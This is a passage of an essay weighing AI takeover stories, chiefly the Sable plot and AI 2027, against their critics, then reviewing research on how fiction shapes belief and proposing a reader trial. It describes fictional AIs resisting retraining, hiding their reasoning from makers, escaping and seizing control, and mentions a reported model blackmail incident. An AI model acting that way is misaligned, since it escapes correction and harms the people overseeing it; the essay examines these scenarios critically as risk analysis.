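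Scott Alexander objected to this invention in his review on Astral Codex Ten. He called it an extra, unjustified assumption, and thought it shifts the story from many AIs that gradually improve to a single AI that suddenly becomes dangerous. He argued that if Yudkowsky and Soares think the invention is likely, they should defend that claim, and if they don't, including it looks like rigging the story. He also found the plot unnecessarily dramatic, since each new twist gives readers another chance to decide that it all sounds crazy. The objection to the invention is a good one, though Alexander is not a neutral judge, since he helped write *AI 2027* and prefers it.

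The video version of the Sable story changes three details, or "knobs" in Dennett's terms. It removes the parallel scaling law, the private language of vectors and Sable's long-term memory. Sable instead reasons in words, as many separate copies, and the world still ends. A writer can therefore reach the ending without the new discovery, but the video can't show that the ending is likely without it, because its makers were retelling a story whose ending they already knew.

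### What Yudkowsky and Soares claim for it

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the story in *Why did you pick this setup?*, part of the online supplement to their book. They call it an illustration that ties together the abstract arguments of Part I, and write that those arguments "are what ultimately carry the case". They set it in the near future because that was easier to write, not because they are sure anything like it will happen soon. They also point out that every detail is another opportunity to be wrong.

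They expect the real future to be full of strange, messy details that would bewilder us, as a description of social media would have bewildered someone in 1925. A story with that many oddities would be hard to follow and hard to believe, so they wrote a tidier one that is "more plausible, and thus less realistic". They knew that readers are prone to the conjunction fallacy and will find a neat chain of events more believable than a true one.

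*Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* says that the story also follows an especially slow and comprehensible course, chosen from among the plausible ones. Galvanic could simply have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have skipped most of the struggle. It suggests that readers would have found this less believable, though real events can move very abruptly. For example, most people first learned of the atomic bomb from the news of its use.

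The index of answers for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes the story's ending as an "actual best guess" about what is physically possible. So the events leading to the ending are an illustration, but the powers that the AI, Sable, has by then are part of what Yudkowsky and Soares believe. A reader could easily miss the difference, because the style of the story doesn't change at that point.

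### How the authors of a forecast wrote a story

*AI 2027* began as a sequel to "What 2026 Looks Like," a scenario that its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, published in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that someone who missed the date on the earlier scenario might take it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after he wrote it. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, where he wrote the new scenario with Eli Lifland, a highly ranked forecaster, and several others.

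In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses each generation of AI to build the next, while a Chinese rival tries to catch up. The story shows superhuman ability mostly through quantities, such as the number of AI copies at work and how much they speed up research. OpenBrain's human employees gradually lose the ability to contribute, which is a less dramatic way to portray a superior mind than a plague or a stolen fortune. Eventually they find that one of their AIs has goals of its own, and a committee votes on whether to slow down. The story has two endings, depending on the vote. In one, people hand the AIs control of the economy and everyone dies. In the other, researchers build AIs they can trust, and humanity settles the solar system.

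The authors published five research supplements along with it, and readers have argued about whether these produced the story or merely decorated it. One critic held that the models hadn't generated the story in any meaningful sense. A more friendly reader compared the timeline model to a rough sum in the middle of a blog post, done to make sure that an idea isn't completely mad. Kokotajlo and Lifland then tried to reconstruct what had happened. They had written the story and the research side by side for months, changing each in the light of the other:

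| Supplement | Its part in the story |
|---|---|
| Timelines | A crude early version helped to set the date at 2027. A later version pointed to 2028, but they kept the date. |
| Speed of takeoff | A simplified older model shaped a practice scenario that they mostly scrapped. Later work suggested the milestones and how much AI speeds up research. |
| Computing power | The results went straight into the story. |
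| AI goals | Early drafts largely decided what the AIs want. |
| Security | It served partly as a check. It confirmed that the theft of an AI was likely and informed the cyberattacks. |

The critic was wrong, at least about computing power and the AIs' goals. But if the same people adjust a story and a model for months until the two fit, the fit isn't independent support for either.

The date is an awkward case because, before the story was published, Kokotajlo's median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly any mental work a human can) had moved to 2028. He thought it as likely to arrive before some point in that year as after it, though he still considered 2027 the single most likely year. He put this in a footnote because rewriting the story would have taken a long time and hardly changed its implications, and he was surprised that people later made so much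 of it.

The mode and the median can easily differ. Suppose a forecaster gives 15 per cent to the years before 2027, 20 per cent to 2027 and 16 per cent to 2028, and spreads the remaining 49 per cent thinly over later years. The mode is 2027 and the median is 2028, and a story set in 2027 still has an 80 per cent chance of being too early or too late. Kokotajlo could defend his choice because a story has to happen in some year, but he and his colleagues had also put that year in the title.

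### Many routes, one ending

Yudkowsky and Soares answer people who, like Critch's listeners, stop worrying once they think of a way to prevent the one disaster described to them. They write that Sable has many options, that the plot follows one of them arbitrarily, and that they would have liked to tell ten stories, or a hundred. If almost all paths lead to the same outcome, the outcome is easy to predict even though the path is not.

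They sketch three other beginnings. In one, somebody finds a way for AIs to learn more efficiently or remember for longer. In another, progress stalls for years until a new method appears. In the third, there is no breakthrough. AIs slowly take over more of the economy, people patch problems as they arise, and one ordinary day the AIs become able to push humanity aside if they act together.

Deep Blue's programmers reasoned in the same way when they expected it to win without knowing how. They had a good deal of evidence about how well it played, though. For AI takeover, the chance of ruin is

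sum over all routes of (chance of the route × chance that it ends in ruin)

and a collection of stories gives neither number. If each of a hundred detailed stories has one chance in a million of coming true, together they cover one ten-thousandth of what might happen. The writer also chose them. Somebody else could fill a book with a hundred stories that end well.

Having many options does help an AI, but how much it helps depends on whether the options fail together. Imagine ten plans, each with a 20 per cent chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is

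1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

If an AI's ten attempts all depend on the same condition, such as nobody looking at a particular set of logs, the chance that at least one succeeds may be no better than 20 per cent. The AI might not get ten attempts, because the first failure could expose it.

The defence therefore needs a claim that holds for nearly every route, including ones nobody has thought of. Yudkowsky and Soares claim both that builders can't reliably give an AI the goals they intend and that a sufficiently clever AI with other goals would defeat them. Part I of the book argues for these claims. Part II describes one case in which both come true, which doesn't make either more probable.

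Yudkowsky and Soares invite unconvinced readers to write an equally detailed story in which things go well. In their experience, such stories make the AI unrealistically weak or unrealistically easy to align (give the goals people want it to have). The exercise is useful because optimists have to say which step of the argument they reject. But it doesn't test the argument well, because the people who judge whether the stories are realistic already accept it.

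*AI 2027* already contains such a story, in the ending where the committee slows down. It presents this ending as a best guess about how humanity could "successfully muddle through", with plenty of luck. The novelist Max Harms, who broadly agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares, finds the ending unrealistic. A reader deciding between the two views would soon have to put both stories aside and ask how hard alignment is.

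### Parables where the evidence should be

A sharp attack on the book came from Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they complain that nearly every chapter either opens with an allegory or is a story. By their count, the chapter on why AIs would have alien goals has about 800 words of dialogue between two alien creatures and more than 1,400 about an imaginary chatbot called Mink. They say it offers "effectively zero empirical research" to support its claim. They have a stake in the answer, since they acknowledge that critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world.

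In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, the LessWrong user S.K. replies to Mechanize Work almost line by line. S.K. calls Yudkowsky's love of metaphor an unfortunate quirk that makes people receive his arguments less well but doesn't affect whether they are sound. S.K. then summarizes each of the book's first six chapters in a sentence or so, which shows that the book contains an argument readers can follow without the stories about aliens. This approach fits John Norton's view that a thought experiment is only as good as the argument inside it.

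Without the parables, the disagreement is about training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it with evolution, which selected humans for spreading their genes, yet humans like ice cream and use contraception. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution could adjust only the genome, whereas training adjusts every connection in an AI's network. They think training is more like raising a child, who will very probably believe that lending money at interest is wrong if everyone around them believes it. A commenter on the essay objected that developers make all those adjustments with a fairly simple rule, chosen largely by trial and error, so they have much less control than the number of connections suggests. Neither position depends on a story, and both could benefit from experiments.

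Barnett and colleagues also say that the theory can't be proved wrong. They wrote in November 2025 that millions of people use AI systems daily and rarely catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a chatbot trained to sound friendly will sound friendly regardless of what it wants. The critics say that, by the same reasoning, a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody.

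The cookie story is also a parable, and it leaves out the fact that we have met a great many colleagues. How much an AI's good behaviour tells us depends on how likely that behaviour is under each theory. Suppose AIs too weak to win have a 95 per cent chance of mostly behaving well under the pessimistic theory, and a 99 per cent chance under the optimistic one. Good behaviour then multiplies the odds of the pessimistic theory by about 0.96, which barely changes them. The critics are right that this makes the pessimistic theory hard to test with the AIs of 2025. But that doesn't make it false, and their own optimism about far more capable systems is just as hard to test. Some of the critics' defenders dispute that last point, arguing that a theory which rules out something definite is better than one that allows everything.

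If a weak model's kindness reveals little about what a superintelligence would want, its bad behaviour can't reveal much either. This is a problem for the book, whose supplement lists incidents such as a Claude model that resorted to blackmail and xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself MechaHitler. Barnett and colleagues observe that blackmail and antisemitism are common human behaviours, and so are poor evidence of alien goals. S.K. offers a stranger example, the fascination with spirals shown by OpenAI's GPT-4o. These incidents do count against the claim that making an AI nice is easy.

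Some defenders of the book said that logical arguments are also evidence, and that it is silly to demand observations of something that doesn't exist yet. Barnett and colleagues had anticipated this. They agreed that asking for an actual hostile superintelligence would be unreasonable, and asked instead for a theory that makes predictions about earlier systems. Their best example of what they object to is a parable about dragons, meant to show that people who enslave young dragons will be roasted however slowly the dragons grow up. In this case the parable does take the place of a premise, because, as they point out, nobody knows how the speed of a dragon's upbringing affects its character.

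Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and essayist, had made a similar complaint in a 2016 talk, "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People". He compared worrying about AI to string theory, because both are fun to think about and can't be tested by experiment. He also used stories of his own. Stephen Hawking was much cleverer than a cat, but would have struggled to get one into a carrier. In 1932 Australian soldiers with machine guns tried to cull a population of emus and largely failed.

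These examples show that the cleverer side can lose a particular contest, which counts against the claim that intelligence always wins. They are weaker evidence about the long run, because humans decide where most pet cats live and whether they breed, and Australian farmers later did much better against the emus with fences and bounties. The comparison with string theory is also dated, since both sides of the dispute over the book now argue about experiments on real AI systems. Cegłowski's remedy was better science fiction, and he recommended Lem.

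### One chance or several

Clara Collier takes AI risk seriously, but in *More Was Possible*, her 2025 review in Asterisk magazine, she finds the book incoherent. Her main complaint concerns fast takeoff, the idea that AI will pass abruptly from below human ability to far above it. She thinks the Sable story and the book's claim that humanity gets only one chance both depend on this idea, yet the book mentions it in only two sentences of the introduction and doesn't defend it. If AIs improve gradually, people can learn from their mistakes with the weaker ones. Yudkowsky told her that his argument doesn't need a fast takeoff, but she disagreed.

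Harms took Yudkowsky's side in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares limited Sable's ability to improve itself, and made it vastly superintelligent only after humanity had lost control, to show that their case doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. He compared the single chance to deflecting an asteroid headed for Earth. People would know a lot about spacecraft before they tried, but they would still get only one attempt.

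The asteroid example helps to separate two claims that the book combines, that humanity gets only one chance and that it is almost certain to waste it. Harms is right that, whether progress is sudden or takes decades, there will be a first AI that could defeat humanity, and nobody can practise on it beforehand. But practice on earlier systems affects the chance of success. A surgeon's first unsupervised operation gives the patient only one chance, and most patients survive because the surgeon has already done many similar operations under supervision. Collier's objection does little to weaken the first claim, but it weakens the second much more.

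Collier also argued with readers about whether Sable's progress in the story is sudden. It looked sudden to her because in a single night Sable learns to influence its own training, forms a plan that works and develops thoughts that its makers can't read. A defender replied that earlier AIs in the story had also thought about avoiding retraining, and that Galvanic's engineers had given Sable a private language. Both descriptions are accurate, since Sable's wishes had precedents in the story but its success did not.

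She had a better point about vocabulary. The book calls an AI's abilities "deep" and the company's safeguards "shallow" tricks. Once a writer has chosen those adjectives, she said, the safeguards are bound to fail, but the reader has learned nothing about actual safeguards. A novelist is entitled to do this, but someone making an argument has to explain how to tell a deep safeguard from a shallow one before it fails.

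### Which parts do they mean?

Saffron Huang, who works on AI's effects on society, had a different complaint about *AI 2027*. In *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, an episode of the Reboot podcast, she said that a "very neat narrative" obscured the research and made it hard to tell which claims the authors would "throw their weight behind". She said they presented themselves as expert forecasters, with charts, but also said they weren't attached to this particular scenario. She asked why, if the possible error was that large, they had drawn this line and not another.

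She also thought the story left people with nothing to do. The fate of the universe depends on whether a committee votes six to four or four to six, which she found a bleak message for anyone who isn't on the committee. A friend of hers in AI safety felt discouraged after reading it. The story could have shown where a law or a company's decision would have changed the outcome.

Jessica recalled that when she debated in school, each team would argue that passing or not passing some law would lead to human extinction, with research to support every link in the chain. She suspected that if an event in *AI 2027* didn't happen on time, its authors would say the general trend was still right.

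Kokotajlo had replied to Huang's original post, and she thought his answers made sense. He didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy but doubted that he had that much influence. He planned to publish a hopeful vision and policy recommendations later, once people understood where things were heading by default. He also preferred a broad public conversation to quiet work with a few powerful people. She still wondered why he hadn't waited and published everything together.

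None of this fully answers her question about which claims the authors stand behind, though the supplements help a patient reader. The date suggests that she was right. The one number nearly everybody remembers from *AI 2027* is 2027, but its lead author already expected a slightly later date when it was published. A short list of claims with a probability beside each would have been duller, but readers could have held the authors to it much more easily.

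### Marking the forecast

But Jessica's suspicion that the authors would never admit to a miss turned out to be unfair. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo published the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. It found that AI was progressing at about 65 per cent of the story's pace on the numerical predictions.

The 65 per cent figure compares actual progress with the predicted pace, so 135 per cent would have been an equally large miss, though it would have worried the authors much more. The result also depends on the averaging method. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gives 58 to 66 per cent for its main combined measures. Averaging over individual predictions gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84, but Lifland and Kokotajlo thought this a worse guide.

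The weakest result, about 17 per cent, was for uplift, which is how much AI speeds up the people who develop AI. The story's takeoff depends on uplift, but nobody can measure it well. One author explained in a discussion on Second Thoughts, a newsletter, that most of the shortfall came from a lower estimate of how much uplift there had been to begin with. The story predates METR's published finding that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. The AI Futures Project accepts that its figure for early 2025 was too high and wishes it had better estimates.

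AI companies' finances have moved in the opposite direction. In the grading, the scores for their revenue and market value averaged 80 per cent. In the same discussion on Second Thoughts, the author said that revenue was further ahead of the story than it had been at the grading, and that market value was now roughly on track.

In the story, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65 per cent of that speed, the same events would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029, which agrees with the dates Lifland and Kokotajlo give. They added that slower growth in computing power and research staff would probably slow progress further, before counting any help from AI itself. The AI Futures Project had already published a new forecasting model in December 2025, and in January 2026 it wrote another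 post to correct misunderstandings about how its forecasts had changed.

*AI 2027* made predictions specific enough to be wrong, and its authors deserve credit for that and for marking them in public. Gwern's story and Sable's can't be checked in the same way. But even a perfect score for 2025 could not show whether the ending in which everyone dies is more likely than the one in which people settle the solar system, because the two share every event until the committee votes.

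A good score would support more limited claims. It would suggest that the authors can extrapolate trends in test results, revenue and computing power, make their figures for the next year somewhat more believable, and count against people who had expected progress to stop. But someone who expected fast progress and obedient AIs would have predicted nearly the same 2025 and would deserve the same credit.

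For that reason, comparing several forecasters is more informative than grading one. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a forecasting survey designed to track something like an "AI 2027 worldview", in which AI automates its own development and dangerous abilities follow. Even there, forecasts about the abilities can be tested sooner than forecasts about what an AI would choose to do with them.

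### What remains without the plot

Without its plot, Gwern's story would be a reading list. He suggests that known techniques could combine into a sudden takeover, and only a worked example can show that they fit together. His suggestion therefore depends more on its story than any claim in the other two works does, and a mistake in one essential step would defeat it until somebody found a replacement for that step. This weakness is easier to forgive because he asks readers to believe less than the others do.

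Part I of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doesn't depend on the story of Sable for any of its premises. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* holds that the only question that matters about such a book is whether its central claim is correct, and a reader could skip Part II when judging that. The story does support the claim that a company could take real precautions against an AI like Sable and still lose control of it, if the steps in the plot are sound. Yudkowsky and Soares made the company, Galvanic, fairly careful so that Sable would have a challenge, and they kept Sable well short of its full powers until late in the plot. That would be worth knowing, but it would show only that such a loss of control is possible. Support for the near-certainty in the book's title has to come from Part I, the part that Collier and the founders of Mechanize dispute most.

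*AI 2027* would keep much of its argument without the story, because its forecasts of computing power, research speed and dates are all in the supplements, where readers can dispute them separately. But the supplements give no reason to think that a committee would get to vote at all, that the vote would be close, or that a company in the middle of a race would obey it. Those events appear only in the story, where they determine whether humanity survives.

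## Do these stories change what readers believe, and for the better?

A scenario such as *AI 2027* reaches many people who will never open its research supplements, and the story may be all they remember. Psychologists have studied the effects of fiction for decades, but they have mostly asked whether a story changes people's beliefs, and much less often whether the new beliefs are more accurate. Suppose the true chance of some AI disaster is 20 per cent, and a story raises every reader's estimate by ten points. A reader who started at 5 per cent ends up closer to the truth, and a reader who started at 40 per cent ends up further away.

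### How far a story moves people

The best-known experiments are in Green and Brock's *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000). Students read "Murder at the Mall", a nine-page story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping centre. They then rated how absorbed they had been, for example whether they had wanted to learn how it ended. Green and Brock call this absorption "transportation", and they compared the more absorbed half with the less absorbed half.

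In the first experiment, with 97 students, the half who were more absorbed in the story thought such violence was more common than the other half did. The difference was a little over 0.4 standard deviations (the standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely answers spread). In the third experiment, with 274 students, the difference was about 0.3.

These differences don't show how much the story changed anyone's beliefs, because every student read it. People who already feared violence might have found the story more absorbing. Green and Brock checked this with 50 students whose beliefs they had recorded five to nine weeks earlier, and those beliefs didn't predict who became absorbed. In a fourth experiment, with 258 participants, they used reading instructions to make some people less absorbed, and those people's beliefs then agreed less with the story. This experiment is much better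 evidence that absorption itself affects beliefs.

Absorbed readers also seem to find less to object to. In the second experiment, 69 students reread the story and circled anything that seemed false to them. The absorbed half circled about four passages each, and the others circled ten or eleven. Noticing mistakes could also be what keeps a reader from becoming absorbed. Either way, a reader enjoying Sable's escape is probably not checking whether each step would work.

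Measuring a story's effect requires comparing people who saw it with people who didn't. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) combined 37 studies of beliefs, with a total of 7,376 participants. The correlation between seeing a story and holding beliefs that fit it was 0.17, equivalent to a difference of about a third of a standard deviation.

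Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment*, reached a similar figure from newer experiments with films, television and radio drama. They found 77 experimental comparisons with 24,380 participants. Compared with people who received no message or an unrelated one, the audience's beliefs moved 0.32 standard deviations towards the story's message (95 per cent confidence interval 0.08 to 0.55). An average audience member would therefore be more convinced than about 62 per cent of the comparison group.

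Across all types of outcome, the average effect was 0.32 in laboratories but only 0.11 in field experiments, where it could easily have been zero. People read forum parables at home, among distractions, so the lower figure may be the better guide. Nearly all the studies that followed the same people over time found that the effect declined. It averaged 0.27 when measured straight away and 0.20 when measured after more than a day, but these figures come from different studies, so the gap between them may not show how quickly the effect fades.

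Most stories about fast minds are printed, and print may be a weak medium for persuasion. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* combined 25 studies with 9,330 participants and found that narratives had only a small effect overall, with a correlation of 0.063, or about an eighth of a standard deviation. The effect was significant for audio and video stories but not for printed ones. This suggests that the animated version of *That Alien Message* may have changed more minds per viewer than Yudkowsky's text did per reader. However, health leaflets are a poor guide to the effects of stories that people recommend to their friends.

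This research offers little guidance on whether to use a story or a plain argument. Rahmani and colleagues found only 14 direct comparisons between a story and a non-story message with the same information. The stories did better by 0.23 standard deviations overall, but the confidence interval ran from −0.13 to 0.60, and for beliefs alone the advantage was 0.01. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, another meta-analysis of health messages, found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on what people intended to do. Parables may therefore be better at getting people to act than at changing what they think.

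Stories may still reach more people than plain messages do. Participants in experiments watch what researchers show them, whereas everyone else can stop. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that a story's main advantage may be the size and variety of its audience, but none of the experiments they collected compared a story with a plain message while letting people opt out. *AI 2027* is a plausible example, since few people would read its five research supplements for pleasure.

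### Facts that come along with the plot

Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts From Fiction*, tested more directly whether stories leave people better informed. In three experiments, people read short stories containing statements about the real world, some of them false, and then took a general knowledge test. Readers used what they had read, right or wrong, and reading the stories more than once increased the effect. They knew they were drawing on the stories, but they were also more likely to believe they had known the answers beforehand, even when the answers were false ones that people who hadn't read the stories rarely gave.

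This matters for fiction that contains numbers. Someone who reads that Bostrom's teacup takes several hours to fall may later remember that wrong figure as something they always knew, and so have no reason to check it.

Warning readers that a story contains errors does little to protect them. In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), students who were warned relied on the errors as much as students who weren't. Easier stories, which should have left readers with more attention to spare, didn't help either, and a third experiment reduced the reliance on errors but didn't eliminate it. A preface explaining that a scenario is only an illustration may therefore protect readers less than intended. But these experiments tested incidental facts, which readers have little reason to question, and people may be more careful with a claim as large as the end of the world.

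Knowing that a story is invented doesn't reliably stop it from changing readers' beliefs either. Green and Brock presented "Murder at the Mall" to some students as a newspaper report and to others as magazine fiction, and in the third experiment they told another group that it was a doctor's dream. The label made little difference to what the students believed afterwards. This may be partly because about a third of the students in the third experiment couldn't correctly say whether their version was true. In the second experiment, among students who remembered the label, the supposed newspaper report had more influence on two of the four measures.

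Other researchers have also found that labelling a story as fact or fiction matters less than one might expect. Hartung, Withers and colleagues (2017), in *When Fiction Is Just as Real as Fact*, gave 1,742 people online a short story described as based on either true or fictional events, and found no difference in how they read it. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* reports mixed results on whether fiction persuades less than fact.

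Green and Brock adapted "Murder at the Mall" from a true story in a book about how people die. But one murder is almost no evidence of how often murders happen in shopping centres, so a true story can mislead readers about frequency just as an invented one can. The story of a real AI that tried to deceive its makers would have the same limitation.

Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely. For *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), Carroll asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Students who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than students who imagined Ford winning did. Carroll also asked some students to explain the victory they had imagined, but this made no difference. Imagining the event was enough to affect their expectations, without the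 stated cause that raised the estimates of Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters.

Carter won the election, so if imagining a result made people think it more likely, the same exercise moved one group towards the truth and the other away from it. In Carroll's second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a college football team. This changed their predictions about whether the team would play in a major bowl game, but not about its win-loss record. The effect is probably real but doesn't appear in every measurement.

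### What happens when the story is about AI

Many scientists worry about how fiction affects opinions of AI. In a 2018 report on AI narratives, the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, traced stories of intelligent machines back to ancient Greece. It was concerned that English-language fiction tends towards exaggerated hopes and fears, which could distort public debate. This history helps us understand what the stories contain, but it can't show how they affected readers.

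Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether science fiction affects opinions on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's decision. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans for a study published in 2018, which they summarised for Good Authority. Calling the weapons "killer robots" didn't increase opposition to them. Before giving their opinions, half the participants said which science fiction films and series they had seen; the other half answered that question afterwards. Being reminded of the films and series first made no significant difference overall.

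Young and Carpenter did find that people who had watched a lot of science fiction were more opposed to such weapons, and that the reminder strengthened their opposition. That could mean that the films had influenced them, or that people who enjoy thinking about dangerous robots both watch the films and worry about the weapons. The reminder was only a list of film titles, which is very little exposure to fiction, so the study is better evidence against the idea that a scary label drives public opinion than against the idea that a story can.

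Science fiction isn't always associated with fear. Brewer and Cuddy surveyed 1,015 Americans for *Who thinks we’ll be uploading minds on terraformed planets?* and found that people who watched more science fiction were more favourable to mind uploading, the technology behind Hanson's ems. This is also only a correlation, but it suggests that "the effect of science fiction" is too broad to measure.

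Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, interviewed 60 students in Budapest who were not on technical courses. They interviewed half before ChatGPT appeared and half after. They asked each student to imagine a terrible future with AI and then a wonderful one, however unlikely, and separately asked what the student expected to happen.

The students found it easy to describe terrible futures. About a third did so largely by naming a film, and one answered, "Like the Matrix!" Their descriptions of wonderful futures were short and vague, with better hospitals and safer streets. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap", and argue that people who can't picture a good future in any detail will find it harder to work towards one.

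Few of the students thought the films would come true, but they tended to expect milder versions of the same problems. Yudkowsky would object that someone who tones down *The Matrix* is still starting from *The Matrix*, and so would overlook a danger that no film has shown. However, the students could tell what they imagined from what they expected, as a good reader of scenario stories must.

The closest thing to a direct test of a story against a plain argument about AI risk is a small pilot study by Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety. He assigned 100 Americans at random to read one of four short texts:

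- a summary of experts' concerns
- an explanation of how machines pursue goals too literally
- an analogy, borrowed from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, about a child who has to hire adults to run a company
- a story about people gradually losing control of AI

Afterwards, 79 per cent said they had become more concerned. The average increase was largest among readers of the story (1.88) and smallest among readers of the explanation (1.24). But if the four texts had been equally effective, chance would have produced differences at least this large about 18 per cent of the time. To have a good chance of detecting differences of this size, Wilson would have needed a little over 200 readers.

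The study also had problems that more readers wouldn't have solved. It had no control group that read an unrelated text, and the participants judged for themselves how much their views had changed. When a researcher asks people who have just read about a catastrophe whether it was worrying, they can guess the expected answer. A fifth of the participants were Wilson's friends and family. Critch's informal trial of his slow-motion film had similar weaknesses.

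*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026 before and after the event, which avoided asking people how much their opinions had changed. It also compared the audience's estimates with those of AI researchers, which is at least a step towards measuring accuracy. But people who choose to attend such a talk are unusual, and without a second audience at a talk on another subject for comparison, nobody can separate what the audience learned from what it thought it ought to say.

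None of these studies had people read a story about a fast mind. The case for or against such stories therefore rests on evidence about murders, elections and films with robots, which may not carry over. Readers have some idea of how common murder is, which can help them resist a story. Few have any idea what a thousandfold speed-up would mean, so a story about one could teach or mislead them more.

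### Scoring readers against the truth

Speed is the easiest part to test, because arithmetic supplies the right answers. A question might be: "A mind thinks a thousand times faster than you do. You take five minutes to answer its message. How long does the wait seem to it?" The answer is about three and a half days. Since guesses will range from minutes to centuries, it makes sense to score them by ratio:

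error = |log₁₀(guess ÷ right answer)|

A guess of eight hours is too low by a factor of about ten and gets an error of 1, while a guess of a year is too high by a factor of about a hundred and gets an error of 2.

A second set of questions should cover bottlenecks. For example, a biologist spends ten weeks on a project, six thinking and four waiting for cells to grow. If she thought a thousand times faster, the project would take four weeks and an hour. A reader who has learned only that fast minds are very fast will divide all ten weeks by a thousand and answer "less than two hours", which is too low by a factor of 400. A story could easily improve people's answers to the first kind of question and worsen their answers to the second, and a researcher who tested only the first kind would count the story as a success.

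Probabilities are harder, because nobody knows the right answer to "How likely is an AI takeover?" Researchers can instead ask about many events that will or won't happen within the next six months, such as whether a certain model will pass a certain test or whether a company will delay a release. For each question they take the probability p that the reader gave, and compute

(p − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The average over all the questions is called the Brier score, and lower is better.

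If a story raises someone's estimates from 30 to 60 per cent, their score improves only if more than 45 per cent of the events happen. But everyone in the study answers the same questions, so an unusually eventful six months would improve every alarmed reader's score, and recruiting more readers wouldn't correct for that. A fair test would need many varied questions, including some where the story would tempt readers to guess too high and some where it would tempt them to guess too low. It would still test only beliefs about the near future, and accuracy there may tell us little about accuracy on superintelligence.

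Researchers could test for the conjunction fallacy right away. They could ask people how likely an AI is to escape by persuading a guard and how likely it is to escape by any means, placing the two questions far apart in a questionnaire. Anyone who gives the first a higher probability has committed the fallacy. If this is more common among people who have just read a story about a persuasive prisoner than among people who haven't, the story has made its readers' beliefs less consistent, whatever the true probability is.

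A counter-story can help show whether readers learned something or were just swayed by the plot. A few weeks after reading about prisoners who escape, some readers could read a version in which the only change is that the prisoners like their makers and are happy to stay. If these readers' estimates of the danger drop back to where they started, they were probably following whichever plot they read last. The answer to the question about the five-minute wait shouldn't change, because it doesn't depend on the plot.

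A plain correction might work just as well as a counter-story. *You don’t have to tell a story!* used three experiments to compare misinformation corrections written as stories with corrections that gave the same information as plain facts, and found that the story form wasn't necessary. If that also holds for misleading parables, writers could correct them with plain facts, which are quicker to write.

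### A trial with four groups

Researchers could run a reasonable online test of whether these stories change what readers believe, and for the better. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) recommend "science fiction science", in which researchers simulate a future technology and randomly assign people to different versions of it. A trial of parables could use the same approach with simpler materials.

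Each participant would read two texts of about 2,000 words, so that every group spends the same time reading. One group would read a parable about fast prisoners and an unrelated story. A second would read a plain argument making the same points as the parable, and an unrelated story. A third would read the parable and the argument, and a fourth would read two unrelated stories. The trial should use at least three parables and three arguments by different writers, because with only one of each it would mostly measure how good that parable was.

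To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between two groups, the researchers would need about 390 people in each. Starting with 500 allows for dropouts before the follow-up. The study wouldn't be especially expensive. Wilson paid about $126 for 80 online participants. If they took four minutes each, half an hour with 2,000 people would cost around $24,000 at the same rate.

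A week before the reading, the researchers would ask how likely an AI is to escape from its makers, hiding the question among others so that nobody guesses the purpose. After the reading they would ask it again, along with the speed and bottleneck questions, the pair of questions that tests consistency, and the six-month forecasts. A month later they would repeat the main questions, give half of each group the story with contented prisoners, and then ask those questions once more. Part of this design has a precedent in *Meaning Through Fiction*, in which Appel, Krause and colleagues compared a full-length film about a humanoid robot with a control film and took measurements at two points in time.

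People who defend these stories as a source of insight should expect different results from people who think that they only persuade:

| Measure | If parables give insight | If parables only persuade |
|---|---|---|
| Speed questions | The parable improves answers, and parable plus argument does best | The parable adds nothing to the argument |
| Bottleneck questions | Answers stay the same or improve | Answers get worse |
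| Consistency | No more contradictions than in the other groups | More contradictions |
| Estimated chance of escape | Rises mainly among people who had given it almost no chance | Rises by a similar amount for everybody |
| After the contented prisoners | Estimates move a little | Estimates fall back to where they started |

For the philosophers, the most important comparison would be between the argument alone and the argument with the parable. Norton would expect the story to teach nothing more to readers who have a clear statement of the argument, while Gendler would expect it to help. Any result in which the parable changed the probabilities people assigned but not their test scores would fit Friedenbach's view.

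The earlier research suggests that the parable would probably raise readers' estimates of the danger about as much as the argument did. It might also improve their answers about speed, which it illustrates, but it probably wouldn't improve their answers about bottlenecks, which it leaves out. That result would support using the stories to teach what a speed-up factor means, then following them with a lesson on Amdahl's law.

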